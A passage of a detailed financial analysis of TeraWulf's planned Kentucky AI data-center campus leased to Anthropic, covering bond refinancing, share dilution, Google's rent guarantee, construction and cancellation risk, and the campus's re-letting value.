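The coverage figures above assume that lenders will wait 20 years for their money. Buyers of high-yield bonds usually want it back within five to ten years. A campus can't earn back its whole cost that quickly, so the owner has to borrow again to repay them. Refinancing risk is the risk that the owner can do this only at a higher rate, or not at all.

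TeraWulf already has bonds in New York that mature before the leases behind them end. The Lake Mariner bonds mature on October 15, 2030, with interest and some principal due twice a year until then, according to *Terawulf completes $3.2 billion senior secured notes offering for data center expansion*. The Fluidstack leases run for ten years. One building's lease started in July 2026, and TeraWulf expects to be collecting rent on the last building by the end of March 2027. When the bonds mature, about six years of rent will be left.

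Whether six years of remaining rent is enough depends on how much TeraWulf has already repaid. At 7.75% interest, $565 million a year for six years can repay a loan of about $2.6 billion. If TeraWulf repaid the bonds evenly over the ten years of the leases, it would owe about $2.2 billion after four years. The remaining rent could comfortably support a new loan of that size.

TeraWulf has been repaying more slowly than that. In June it listed $91 million of long-term debt as due within a year, which is less than 3% of the Lake Mariner bonds. At that pace it would still owe about $2.8 billion in October 2030, more than the remaining rent could repay even if interest rates hadn't changed. New lenders would then depend on Fluidstack renewing or another tenant moving in. Repayments will probably speed up once every hall is open, and a smaller tenant, Core42, also pays rent at Lake Mariner, but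 a balance of $2.8 billion is still plausible.

The Abernathy bonds are similar. Yahoo Finance's *TeraWulf and Fluidstack joint venture plans $1.275B secured note offering* listed planned principal payments of $19 million in 2026, rising to $85 million by 2031. Even if the venture paid $85 million every year from 2026 through 2030, two-thirds of the debt would remain. The venture must also offer bondholders half of any excess cash, which could reduce the debt faster. Whoever buys TeraWulf's stake will soon take on the problem of repaying the rest.

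Borrowing this way makes sense because lenders charge more while a campus is half-built, and an owner that expects to finish on time doesn't want to pay construction-stage interest for 20 years. If Lake Mariner is full and its tenants are paying rent in 2030, TeraWulf may be able to replace its 7.75% bonds with debt at a lower rate, though that also depends on the credit market that year.

The Kentucky bonds would be easier to refinance than Lake Mariner's, because more of the lease would be left. Suppose they matured after five years, when TeraWulf had made three of the twenty equal payments. It would still owe $4.6 billion, but with 17 years of rent to come. If the interest rate had risen by two percentage points, to 9.75%, the yearly payment would rise from $500 million to about $569 million. Rent after costs would be about $657 million by then, so coverage would be 1.15 instead of 1.31.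 Less money would be left for TeraWulf's shareholders, but the project could still pay its debts.

That calculation leaves out the possibility that the bonds can't be refinanced at all. If investors refused to lend to AI projects at any interest rate in 2031, 17 years of future rent would not provide $4.6 billion in cash when the bonds came due.

### The share price

Equity is the other way to pay for a campus, and it became much more expensive in the second half of 2026 as TeraWulf's share price fell. TeraWulf sold shares at $19 in April. William Blair, an investment bank, quoted a price of $15.97 in late August. TeraWulf's market value of $5.8 billion on November 4 works out to about $11.60 a share, based on June's share count.

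The fall since the start of July was even steeper, because the price had risen after the April sale. Its size can be estimated from the warrants that Google received for supporting Lake Mariner, which cost almost nothing to exercise, so their value moves almost exactly with the share price. TeraWulf's balance sheet showed $1.82 billion of warrants on June 30. Over the next three months their value fell by about $728 million, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026), which implies a fall of about 40% in the share price. If Google held all of those warrants, and they still covered about 14% of the company, TeraWulf was worth roughly $13 billion at midyear and had lost more than half of that by November 4.

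(Accounting rules turned this into good news. The warrants are a liability, so when they lose value TeraWulf records a gain. It reported a net profit of about $710 million for the third quarter, all of it due to the fall in its own share price.)

Institutional investors lost enthusiasm for data center shares in the third quarter, according to The News International, so the fall in TeraWulf's shares was not entirely due to the company. But TeraWulf is also heavily in debt. TeraWulf (2026) put its total debt at $5.8 billion on March 31, including $2.5 billion of convertible notes. If it repaid the bridge loan and issued $5 billion of Kentucky bonds, the total would be about $10.7 billion, nearly twice the market value of its shares in early November. The shares fell about another 4% overnight after the Financial Times reported the bond plan.

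The cost of equity is the return that shareholders expect, and when a company sells new shares, that cost shows up as the portion of the company it has to give up. To raise $1 billion at $19 a share, TeraWulf has to issue about 53 million shares. At $11.60, it has to issue 86 million, or 17% of the June share count. TeraWulf was therefore fortunate to sell in April, and the fall in its share price shouldn't affect the equity for the Kentucky campus unless the campus goes over budget.

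The low share price matters more for TeraWulf's future projects and for its convertible notes. Holders will exchange the notes for shares only if the share price is high enough. Otherwise they want cash, and TeraWulf listed $1.1 billion of these notes as short-term debt in June. A low share price also makes borrowing more attractive than selling shares, which may be one reason the Kentucky bond sale is so large.

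William Blair analyst Jed Dorsheimer was much more optimistic, forecasting that TeraWulf's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) would reach $724 million in 2027 and $1.33 billion in 2028. At 7.75%, interest on the Lake Mariner and Kentucky bonds together would be about $636 million a year, so the 2028 EBITDA would cover it twice. Reaching that figure would require Kentucky to open on schedule. In the third quarter of 2026, TeraWulf's adjusted EBITDA was a loss of $12.8 million. William Blair disclosed that it hopes to earn investment banking fees from TeraWulf.

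### The case for long leases

TeraWulf argues that long leases make its projects possible to finance. Its April prospectus describes leases of 10 to 25 years, some with support from an investment-grade company, and says these features make the revenue more durable and easier to borrow against. In November 2025, its management presented the Lake Mariner bonds as proof of a "repeatable" model, in which TeraWulf secures a site, signs a tenant, borrows, builds and collects rent.

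The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose lenders want coverage of 1.2 in the first year and want the lease to repay the whole loan. At 7.75%, with the base case's first-year rent, the amount they would lend depends on the length of the lease as follows:

| Length of lease | Largest loan |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.0 billion |
| 10 years | $3.4 billion |
| 15 years | $4.4 billion |
| 20 years | $5.0 billion |

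A five-year lease would pay for less than half of the $6 billion plan. The benefit of extra years shrinks as the lease gets longer. Going from five years to ten adds $1.4 billion, while going from fifteen to twenty adds less than half as much. The table slightly understates how much a short lease would pay for, since a landlord would normally charge higher rent for one.

Lake Mariner complicates the company's argument. TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion there on ten-year leases, about 82% of the project's $3.9 billion cost and almost the same share that it hopes to borrow in Kentucky. Investors wanted to buy three times as much of the debt, so a ten-year lease was clearly long enough to attract lenders. But Lake Mariner is cheaper to build, at about $8.9 million per megawatt against $10 million to $12 million in Kentucky, and its bond investors accepted the risk that the rent would end before the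 debt was repaid.

If Anthropic had insisted on a ten-year lease in Kentucky at the same rent, and lenders had required full repayment within the lease, TeraWulf would have needed about $2.6 billion of equity instead of $1 billion. At November's share price, the extra $1.6 billion would have required issuing about 138 million new shares, or 28% of the number outstanding in June.

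## Google's guarantee and the construction period before it starts

Anthropic can afford the Kentucky rent today, but lenders have to consider whether it will still be able to pay in the 2030s and 2040s, so they would like a financially stronger company, such as Google, to back it. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google's senior debt is rated AA+ by S&P and Aa2 by Moody's. KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in October, nine steps below AA+.

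A guarantee matters more for a campus with one tenant than for an office block with fifty, where the landlord loses about 2% of the rent if one tenant fails. If Anthropic fails, TeraWulf loses all the rent from the campus, so lenders are unlikely to treat the bonds as safer than Anthropic unless someone else also promises to pay.

Google's guarantee is valuable to TeraWulf because it can lower the company's borrowing costs. If it reduced the interest rate on $5 billion of 20-year debt from 9% to 7.75%, TeraWulf would pay about $48 million less a year, and first-year coverage would rise from 1.1 to 1.2. These rates are illustrative because the bonds haven't been priced yet.

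### What Google agreed to do

Five companies signed the agreements of November 4, 2026: Google, Anthropic, TeraWulf and two TeraWulf subsidiaries, Raylan Data and Justified DataPower. Each building has its own agreement. Google's obligation on a building begins when the last data hall in that building reaches its commencement date.

If Anthropic then misses a payment or goes bankrupt, Google receives a notice and has two options, according to 智东西. It can pay the rent due and replace Anthropic as the tenant. Under certain conditions, it can instead pay an agreed termination fee and gain the right to take the equity in Raylan Data, the landlord. Google would then own the campus instead of renting it, and TeraWulf's shareholders would lose their stake in it. Bondholders would presumably insist that the fee be large enough to repay them first.

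智东西 doesn't give the conditions or the size of the fee. It also says Google "can" choose either response, which leaves some doubt about whether Google could decline both. Google probably couldn't, because the same account calls its support an obligation, and lenders would place little value on a guarantee that Google could ignore.

Google's guarantee appears to cover Anthropic's rent. Moadel and 智东西 both describe support for Anthropic's leases, and a start date that depends on the last data hall makes sense only for a promise about rent. ServerNews reports that Google would instead take responsibility for TeraWulf's debt if TeraWulf failed to pay, which looks like a mistake. If TeraWulf ran out of money in 2027 with the buildings half-finished, a debt guarantee would require Google to repay the bondholders, while under a rent guarantee it would owe nothing because no rent would be due.

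It is less clear whether Google's guarantee has a dollar limit. The accounts by Moadel, 智东西 and Faisal don't mention one, but 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026) reports that Google is backing only part of Anthropic's obligations. "Part" could refer to a cap or to the limited period. A cap is plausible because Google set one in both of its earlier deals with TeraWulf.

Google's fee is also unpublished. According to Faisal, Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay it. In the illustration above, TeraWulf would gain from the guarantee as long as its share of the fee stayed below $48 million a year.

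### How long the guarantee might last

Google's guarantee ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. Faisal reports that TeraWulf expects this in 2028, and the last data halls are due in the second quarter of that year. If both forecasts are right, the guarantee will last for months.

The table shows how much rent would come due while the guarantee was in force. It uses the base case and, for simplicity, assumes that the guarantee starts on all three buildings at the end of June 2028.

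| Guarantee ends | Time in force | Rent due in that time | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 or earlier | None | None | 0% |
| September 2028 | 3 months | $177 million | 0.9% |
| December 2028 | 6 months | $354 million | 1.9% |
| June 2030 | 2 years | $1.4 billion | 7.6% |
| June 2033 | 5 years | $3.8 billion | 20% |
| Never | 20 years | $19 billion | 100% |

A building that opened fully in December 2027 would have had up to a year of cover by the end of 2028. But the guarantee would presumably never start if Anthropic earned its rating before TeraWulf finished construction.

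In the December 2028 row, if TeraWulf sells its bonds in December 2026, bondholders would go a year and a half without Google's guarantee, have it for six months, and then rely on Anthropic alone for nineteen and a half years.

Google could end up paying more than the rent in the table, so calling the guarantee almost worthless would be too harsh. If Anthropic defaulted in the fifth month and Google took over the lease, Google could be the tenant until 2048.

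The other reason is that the guarantee lasts longest when lenders most need it. If Anthropic's business disappoints and it never receives the rating, the guarantee remains in place. Google can leave only after Anthropic receives the rating, when lenders may be willing to accept Anthropic's credit alone.

That still leaves two gaps. Anthropic could fail before the last hall opens, though a company with its cash would have to collapse very fast, or it could earn the rating, release Google, and decline later. The second is quite realistic over twenty years. Ford lost its investment-grade ratings in 2005, regained them in 2012, lost them again by 2020 and had them back in 2023. A tenant with that record would have released its guarantor in 2012 and been junk-rated by 2020.

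A clause reviving Google's guarantee after a downgrade would close most of this gap. None of the accounts mentions one, and Google would have good reason to refuse it, since it would be potentially liable for up to twenty years. The three-month test protects lenders only against a rating that the agencies withdraw almost immediately.

Even without a downgrade, the release would leave bondholders relying on a tenant that might be rated as low as BBB-, eight steps below Google's AA+. The bonds will probably still be outstanding at that point, and whoever refinances them will be lending on Anthropic's credit alone.

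### When Anthropic might earn the rating

TeraWulf's forecast of 2028 is compatible with Blackstone's doubts about an early rating. According to The News International, the bond sale assumes a rating in the "near term," which also fits the forecast if "near term" means a year or two.

Anthropic must get a "strong" investment-grade rating, in Faisal's words, before Google is released from its guarantee, but the exact threshold is not public. Anthropic, which KBRA rates BB+, would need to rise one step if the threshold is BBB- and three if it is BBB+, in which case 2028 starts to look optimistic. The agreement might also require ratings from two agencies, or exclude KBRA.

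Reaching investment grade in two years would be very quick by the standards of other technology companies. S&P first rated Uber investment grade in 2024, five years after it listed, and Tesla in 2022, twelve years after it listed.

Anthropic is much richer than either company was at the same stage, though. KBRA published its rating in October, before Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling shares. Anthropic also generated cash in the first half of 2026, which many newly listed technology companies can't do. An agency that mostly asked whether Anthropic could pay its bills over the next two or three years would have a fairly easy decision.

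Anthropic's spending commitments could hold back its credit rating. Rating agencies count leases and other long contracts when they judge how indebted a company is, and Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion while many of its customers can leave with little notice. It also keeps signing new contracts. Raising a lot of cash may not bring a company closer to a better rating if its obligations grow just as fast.

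2028 is a reasonable guess, but lenders shouldn't depend on it. Lenders to the Anthropic-backed project in Norway had similar doubts in October, when the debt offered included a credit-rating provision and high interest rates, according to DiMauro and Hoffman. The Kentucky bondholders keep Google's support if the rating is late, so the risk to them is that it comes on time and is later lost.

### Delays and overruns

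Until Google's guarantee starts, TeraWulf and its lenders carry the construction risk, as Moadel pointed out. This period includes some months when Anthropic is already paying rent. For example, if a Kentucky building has four data halls and three open in January 2028, Anthropic pays rent on those three, but Google owes nothing on any of them until the fourth opens. Because there are three agreements, a delay at one building doesn't postpone the guarantee for the other two.

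Delay is expensive for TeraWulf even if Anthropic is patient. Interest on $5 billion at 7.75% is about $32 million a month, and base-case rent for the full campus is about $59 million a month. If the whole campus opened six months late, TeraWulf would have to pay about $194 million of extra interest and wait six months for $354 million of rent. It would probably receive that rent eventually, since each hall's 20-year term should run from its own commencement date, but it would not recover the interest.

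A landlord that delivers late often also owes the tenant compensation, usually free rent. One free day for each day of delay, for example, would cost TeraWulf another $354 million. Neither company has disclosed what the Kentucky leases provide for late delivery.

Cost overruns could hurt TeraWulf more. Moadel puts the development costs at $4 billion to $4.5 billion. A 20% overrun on the midpoint would add $850 million, about 15% of TeraWulf's market value in early November. The $6 billion financing plan may include some reserve for this.

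TeraWulf's record at Lake Mariner is mixed. StatementDog's *TeraWulf Inc. (WULF) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's second-quarter earnings call, reports that one building there (CB-3) is open and earning rent and another (CB-4) is in commissioning, the testing stage before handover. Management said a third, CB-5, was advancing on an "updated customer aligned schedule". In August 2025 TeraWulf had expected CB-5 to begin operating in the second half of 2026. By November 2026 it expected to be collecting rent on the last building by the end of March 2027.

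A slip of a few months is common in this industry. The wording suggests that the customer wanted or at least accepted the new dates, though it could also be a polite way to describe a delay. A similar slip in Kentucky would move the last halls from the second quarter of 2028 to the second half of the year, close to when TeraWulf expects Google to drop out.

Electricity is less of a risk at Hawesville than at most sites because the transmission lines and substation already exist. But Century ran the smelter from 1969 to 2022, according to ServerNews, so some of the electrical equipment TeraWulf bought may be old. A smelter also uses electricity very differently from a data center. TeraWulf still needs new transformers, switchgear and backup generators for three large buildings, and a large transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

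### The Fluor contract

In November, TeraWulf signed a contract with Fluor, a large engineering and construction firm based in Texas, to design and construct the three buildings and buy the equipment. ServerNews calls it a turnkey contract, meaning that Fluor is supposed to hand over buildings that are ready for use.

In March, four months before it had a tenant, TeraWulf arranged the bridge loan and gave Fluor limited permission to start work. Owners normally use such permission to start design work and reserve equipment with long waiting times. This was a risk, but TeraWulf did find a tenant, and a first opening in late 2027 would look much less likely if it had waited.

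A turnkey contract shifts some risk from the owner to the contractor. If an owner hires a designer, an equipment supplier and a builder separately, each can blame the other two when something doesn't fit. Fluor is doing all three jobs, so TeraWulf has one company to hold responsible.

Who pays for overruns depends on the price terms, which the published accounts of the contract omit. Fluor would absorb most overruns under a fixed price, but under a reimbursable contract TeraWulf would pay Fluor's actual costs plus a fee and so keep most of the risk. Fluor lost heavily on fixed-price projects in the late 2010s and has since moved away from them. By mid-2025, about 80% of its backlog was reimbursable, so TeraWulf may be carrying more of the risk than "turnkey" implies. The $4 billion in the headline of Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) refers to the campus and matches TeraWulf's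 own estimate, so it doesn't show how Fluor gets paid.

Contracts of this kind usually make the builder pay damages for each day of delay, up to a limit. If the price were $4 billion and the limit 10%, Fluor would owe at most $400 million, or about seven months' rent. Builders also get more time, and often more money, when the delay comes from the power company, extreme weather or changes the customer requested. A lender would want to know whether Fluor's deadlines match the ones TeraWulf has promised Anthropic. If Fluor's deadline were in September and TeraWulf's were in June, TeraWulf would bear the cost of those three months.

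### Whether Anthropic could leave

Data center leases often let the tenant cancel if the landlord hasn't delivered by a final deadline. It is not public whether the Kentucky leases include such a clause. If they do, it is probably the most dangerous clause in the contract for bondholders. Google's guarantee wouldn't help them, because an unfinished building has no guarantor and a lawful cancellation isn't a default.

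Anthropic would be unlikely to use such a right under the conditions of late 2026, when it was short of computing capacity and paying extra for short-term contracts. A campus six months late would still have been welcome. In November 2025, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had to cut its revenue forecast because an outside developer was late with a data center, and the main complaint was that it couldn't get the capacity fast enough.

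Anthropic would use a right to cancel for late delivery when it no longer wanted the building. If demand for AI weakened in 2028 while TeraWulf was running late, Anthropic could leave without owing twenty years of rent, or threaten to leave unless TeraWulf lowered the rent. TeraWulf can protect itself only by finishing on time. Its lenders can ask for a late delivery deadline, a right to finish the building themselves, or both.

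### Local opposition

Opponents can also slow a project down by challenging its permits or pressing officials for new restrictions. The pushback at Hawesville that Skibell reported in July evidently didn't stop the project, because TeraWulf signed the full Fluor contract four months later. The site's industrial history should help, since people who lived near a smelter for half a century may still object to a data center, but they can't easily argue that it would spoil undeveloped land.

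State politics could matter more. The governor-elect of Texas pledged in 2026 to impose a moratorium on data centers. Moadel reported that on November 4, the day TeraWulf disclosed Google's guarantee, Cipher Digital's shares fell 18% and IREN's fell 9%. Both are former bitcoin miners whose planned projects are all in Texas. TeraWulf's shares were down 4% by the afternoon and 6.6% at the close.

Moadel suggests that Google's support may have cushioned TeraWulf, but TeraWulf had also agreed in July to sell its stake in its Texas project, which would explain a smaller fall on its own. A similar pledge in Kentucky would mainly threaten Muskie, TeraWulf's less advanced site there, because politicians find it easier to block a project that hasn't started than one with three buildings under construction and a tenant waiting.

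### Google's earlier guarantees for TeraWulf

Google had backed two other TeraWulf projects before Kentucky, both leased by Fluidstack. Paul, Weiss reported that Lake Mariner had $6.7 billion in contracted revenue over ten years, of which Google backed $3.2 billion. It also reported that Fluidstack committed to 25 years and $9.5 billion for 168 MW at Abernathy, in Texas, and that Google backed $1.3 billion.

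| | Lake Mariner | Abernathy | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
| Length of lease | 10 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| Contracted revenue | $6.7 billion | $9.5 billion | $19 billion |
| Rent backed by Google | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion | Not published |
| Share of contracted revenue | 48% | 14% | Not published |
| Project bonds | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion | About $5 billion planned |

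The share of the rent that Google guarantees differs widely between the two older projects, but in both cases the guaranteed amount matches the amount of the bonds. The parties evidently sized the guarantee to meet the lenders' needs. If they did the same in Kentucky, Google's limit would be about $5 billion, or 26% of the contracted revenue. That would be consistent with 财联社's report that Google is backing only part of Anthropic's obligations.

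Google's compensation for guaranteeing rent has changed. In August 2025 it backed $1.8 billion of rent at Lake Mariner and received warrants on about 41 million TeraWulf shares, 智东西 reports. When Google raised its support to $3.2 billion, its warrants rose to about 14% of TeraWulf. Google made a similar deal with Cipher, then called Cipher Mining, in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Google backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's rent in return for 5.4% of Cipher.

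Warrants turned out to be an expensive way for TeraWulf to pay for Google's guarantee. They were worth about $1.1 billion at the end of September 2026, even after a steep fall in TeraWulf's share price. If Google held all of them, TeraWulf's shareholders had given up value equal to about a third of the amount Google guaranteed. A cash fee in Kentucky, shared with Anthropic, is probably a better deal for shareholders. TeraWulf had more bargaining power by then, and Anthropic had its own reasons to get the campus financed.

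In the older deals at Lake Mariner, as in Kentucky, Google can take over the lease or pay a termination fee if the tenant fails. But Google can exit the Kentucky deal because Anthropic has a credible path to an investment-grade rating. Fluidstack, a much smaller company, has no such path in sight.

### Google's other interests in Anthropic

Google owns shares in Anthropic, provides it with cloud computing, and designs many of the chips it uses. ServerNews reports that Anthropic is buying a million of Google's TPUs through Broadcom. *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses part of Lake Mariner, in New York, through Fluidstack. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Google might have to cover rent there as well.

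A reasonable objection to such guarantees is that they are weakest when lenders need them, a problem banks call wrong-way risk. If a slump in AI ruined Anthropic, Google would also lose a large customer, much of the value of its shares and some of its chip orders, just as it had to pay the bills from Kentucky.

Google gets most of its revenue from advertising, and its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. The first year's rent in Kentucky is about 0.5% of that. Even if Google had to pay the entire $19 billion, plus everything it promised at Lake Mariner, Abernathy and Cipher, the total would be about $25 billion, less than a fifth of Alphabet's 2025 profit. Google would also have many years to pay most of it.

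The overlap can matter only so much, because the chance that both companies fail can't exceed the chance that Google does. Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of failing over some period and Google a 1% chance. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 0.1%. If they were linked as closely as possible, it would be 1%. That is ten times as high, but still well below the 10% risk lenders would face if they relied on Anthropic alone.

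The reply is therefore mostly right about Google's ability to pay, but it is less certain what Google would choose to do. In a slump, Google would have spare data centers and little use for another 401 MW in Kentucky, so it would look for the cheapest response the agreements allow. That might well be the termination fee. If the leases were worth less than the fee, Google might prefer to negotiate, and TeraWulf would be dealing with a much larger company that may still own warrants on TeraWulf's shares.

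The overlap helps lenders in one respect. Unlike a bank that had only guaranteed the rent, Google would lose far more than the Kentucky rent if Anthropic failed. It might therefore put money into Anthropic or relax its own payment terms for the company long before TeraWulf missed a payment. But Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models and has no obligation to rescue it.

An independent guarantor would be better, but there may not be one at an acceptable price. ServerNews reports that Nscale, another AI cloud company, has been seeking a guarantor for a data center it wants to build for Anthropic, with Nvidia as the candidate. Broadcom guaranteed debt on chips that Anthropic leases. Google, Nvidia and Broadcom all profit when Anthropic gets more computing capacity, which is why they are willing to take a risk that a bank or insurer would charge much more for.

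## What the campus would be worth to another tenant

If Anthropic left the Kentucky campus early, TeraWulf would need another tenant for its three very large buildings. The re-letting value is the present value of the next tenant's rent, minus the landlord's running costs and the cost of altering the halls. Every month the halls stand empty reduces that value. Under reasonable assumptions, it could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly the value of Anthropic's lease.

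If Anthropic left the campus, it would take its chips with it, or the companies that lease it the chips would remove them. The next tenant would get power, cooling and mostly empty rooms, so the age and design of those rooms matter a great deal.

### How long each part lasts

| Part | Typical life | Likely state in 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 4 to 9 years | Replaced two or three times |
| Cooling plant | 15 to 25 years | Worn out or close to it |
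| Transformers and similar equipment | 30 to 35 years | Usable |
| Building | 30 to 50 years | Usable |
| Grid connection | Indefinite, with maintenance | Usable |

The low figure for chips and the figure for power equipment come from *Data Centers*, a Columbia Business School presentation (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). SitusAMC, a real estate finance firm, gives the range for buildings. The cooling figure is an ordinary engineering estimate for chillers and pumps.

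Chips can physically last longer than six years. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that Google's cloud business retired Nvidia's P100 chip nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At one research center, operators replaced fewer than 1% of their newer Nvidia chips a year.

A chip's income falls much faster. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by September 2026 the same chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) separates useful life from economic life because a chip may still work after its first contract ends, but customers may not pay an attractive price for it.

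In late 2025 the skeptics had the stronger case. The investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of assuming that their chips would last too long, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) cited a 70% fall in the rental price of Nvidia's H100 as a sign of weak demand for used chips. But the price of one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to Zeoli. In August CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The longer lifetimes look right for now, though in large part because computing capacity is scarce.

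Landlords benefit when old chips stay profitable. By Zeoli's figures, running an A100 costs about 5 cents an hour in electricity and 36 cents in data center space. Even if the chip rents for $1.02 an hour, its owner could pay more than twice as much for space and still be better off running it.

### Refitting the halls

Data center computers sit in cabinets called racks, and each generation of AI chips has drawn more power per rack. *State of the Market*, by the property broker CBRE, puts older servers at 3 to 10 kilowatts (kW) per rack, which fans and cold air can cool. A 100 kW rack of AI chips needs liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh gives 130 to 250 kW or more for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia said in 2025 that Kyber, the rack planned for its later Rubin Ultra chips, would draw about 600 kW, and Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce* (2026) cites a market researcher's estimate of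 up to 1,300 kW.

The Kentucky campus's 401 MW would supply about 3,100 racks at 130 kW each, or about 670 at 600 kW. The total power and heat would be the same, so the substation, the large transformers and most of the chillers would still be the right size. But inside the hall, the pipes and cables to each rack would have to carry more than four times as much heat and power. The racks would also be heavier, and much of the floor might be empty.

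Voltage may change too. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 600 kW rack would need about 11,000 amps at 54 volts, a common level inside today's AI racks, but only 750 amps at 800 volts, which thinner cables can carry. Nvidia offers an 800-volt power system as an option for Vera Rubin, and TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects wider use with Rubin Ultra.

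TeraWulf has to settle its design before all this is clear. The first Kentucky halls are due in late 2027, but Nvidia's Kyber rack has reportedly slipped to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Anthropic may also fill the halls with Google's chips, which come in different racks. A hall that suits Google's racks could still need work before it suited a tenant that uses Nvidia's.

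Liquid-cooled AI halls are new, and few landlords have refitted one, so any estimate of the cost is rough. By common industry estimates, cooling accounts for 15% to 20% of the cost of building a data center and electrical equipment for 40% to 45%. At $11 million per megawatt, the middle of TeraWulf's range, cooling would cost about $2 million per megawatt and electrical equipment somewhat less than $5 million.

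| Work | Cost per megawatt | Cost for 401 MW |
|---|---|---|
| New pipes and power connections to the racks | $1 million | $0.4 billion |
| All of the cooling plant | $2 million | $0.8 billion |
| All of the cooling and nearly half of the electrical plant | $4 million | $1.6 billion |
| A new building | $14 million to $16 million | $5.6 billion to $6.4 billion |

The figures in the first three rows are illustrative. The last row uses the price of the most demanding new construction in CBRE's *Midyear Outlook*. That price is a ceiling on the cost of a refit, because nobody would pay more for a refit than for a new building on the same site.

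TeraWulf could also lose rent during a refit. CBRE reports that converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can take more than six months. The Kentucky campus should be quicker to refit if it opens with liquid cooling, but six months without rent in year six of the base case would cost TeraWulf about $410 million, as much as the cheapest refit in the table.

None of this makes the halls obsolete. Nvidia's chief executive has quoted $35 million per megawatt for its products, so a refit at $2 million per megawatt adds about 6% to the cost of filling a hall. New chips also do far more with the same electricity. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia advertises about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for its predecessor. Even if the true gain is three or four times, a tenant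 would be willing to pay for new pipes to get it.

### Market rents

The Kentucky rent averages about $197 per kilowatt per month over 20 years, well above what landlords were asking for large blocks of capacity in 2026.

| Rent | Per kilowatt per month |
|---|---|
| Kentucky, 20-year average | $197 |
| Kentucky, first year of the base case | $147 |
| North America, over 20 MW, end of 2025 | $141 |
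| North America, 5 to 20 MW, end of 2025 | $156 |
| Northern Virginia, over 10 MW, first half of 2026 | $160 to $185 |
| Chicago, 250 to 500 kW, early 2026 | $200 to $230 |
| Existing leases behind data center bonds, 2019 to 2025 | $104 |

The two North American averages come from the broker JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026), and the Chicago range comes from CBRE, another broker. The Virginia range comes from *CBRE*, a Data Center Frontier article on CBRE's midyear figures. CBRE also reported that asking rents for blocks over 10 MW rose 6.7% in the first half of 2026, which would put the $141 rent at about $150 by midyear.

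The $197 includes rent that Anthropic will pay in the 2040s, so the first-year rent of $147 is a fairer comparison with today's market. It looks ordinary next to the market rent of $141. The base-case rent reaches $197 only in year eleven, around 2038. Market rents would have to rise 2.7% a year to match it by then, and Batson expects them to rise 7% a year through 2030.

If Anthropic pays a flat $197 from the start, it pays 40% more than the $141 average for large blocks, and TeraWulf's rent would fall by 28% if a replacement tenant paid that average. Such a premium is plausible, because Batson notes that landlords commonly charge early-stage companies more, although outside guarantees have reduced the difference in some cases.

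The rents also cover different things. JLL's figures for these sizes exclude electricity, but under the customary US lease the landlord pays the other running costs. If Anthropic pays those costs itself under a triple-net lease, and they would otherwise take 15% of the rent, its $147 is worth as much to TeraWulf as $173 under a customary lease.

Small tenants also pay more per kilowatt than large ones, so the average of $196.25 in CBRE's *State of the Market* for late 2025 is a poor comparison for Kentucky, even though the figures closely match. That average applies to blocks of 250 to 500 kW, about a thousandth of the size of the Kentucky campus.

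The $104 in the last row comes from *Data center valuations and potential disputes* (2026), in which the consulting firm CRA analyzed 54 bond issues backed by data centers. It is lower partly because tenants signed many of the data centers' leases years ago. CRA found lower rents per kilowatt in portfolios with more capacity and in those that depended more on their five largest tenants. The Kentucky campus is large and has one tenant, so its rent should be at the low end of the market, apart from any premium for Anthropic's credit.

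### The value of the grid connection

The best argument for a high re-letting value is that a new tenant would have trouble finding 401 MW elsewhere. Connecting a data center to the grid takes an average of four years or more across much of North America, according to Batson, and CBRE's midyear report mentions waits of over ten years in some markets. William Blair's Dorsheimer has a reason to flatter TeraWulf, but he is right about the shortage when he calls "time to power" the force multiplier in AI computing.

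JLL puts vacancy at 1% across North America, and CBRE puts it at 1.4% in the eight largest markets. Based on the figures in CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), those eight markets had 148 MW available in mid-2026. The Kentucky campus has 2.7 times that capacity. If Anthropic had left a finished campus that summer, TeraWulf could probably have attracted several bidders within weeks.

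Part of the grid connection's value is what it would cost to build another. Van Nieuwerburgh budgets $0.4 billion for the substations, transmission upgrades and grid connection of a 200 MW data center. At the same cost per megawatt, the Kentucky campus would need about $0.8 billion. TeraWulf paid $302 million for the entire Hawesville site, so it appears to have bought the connection for less than it would cost to build.

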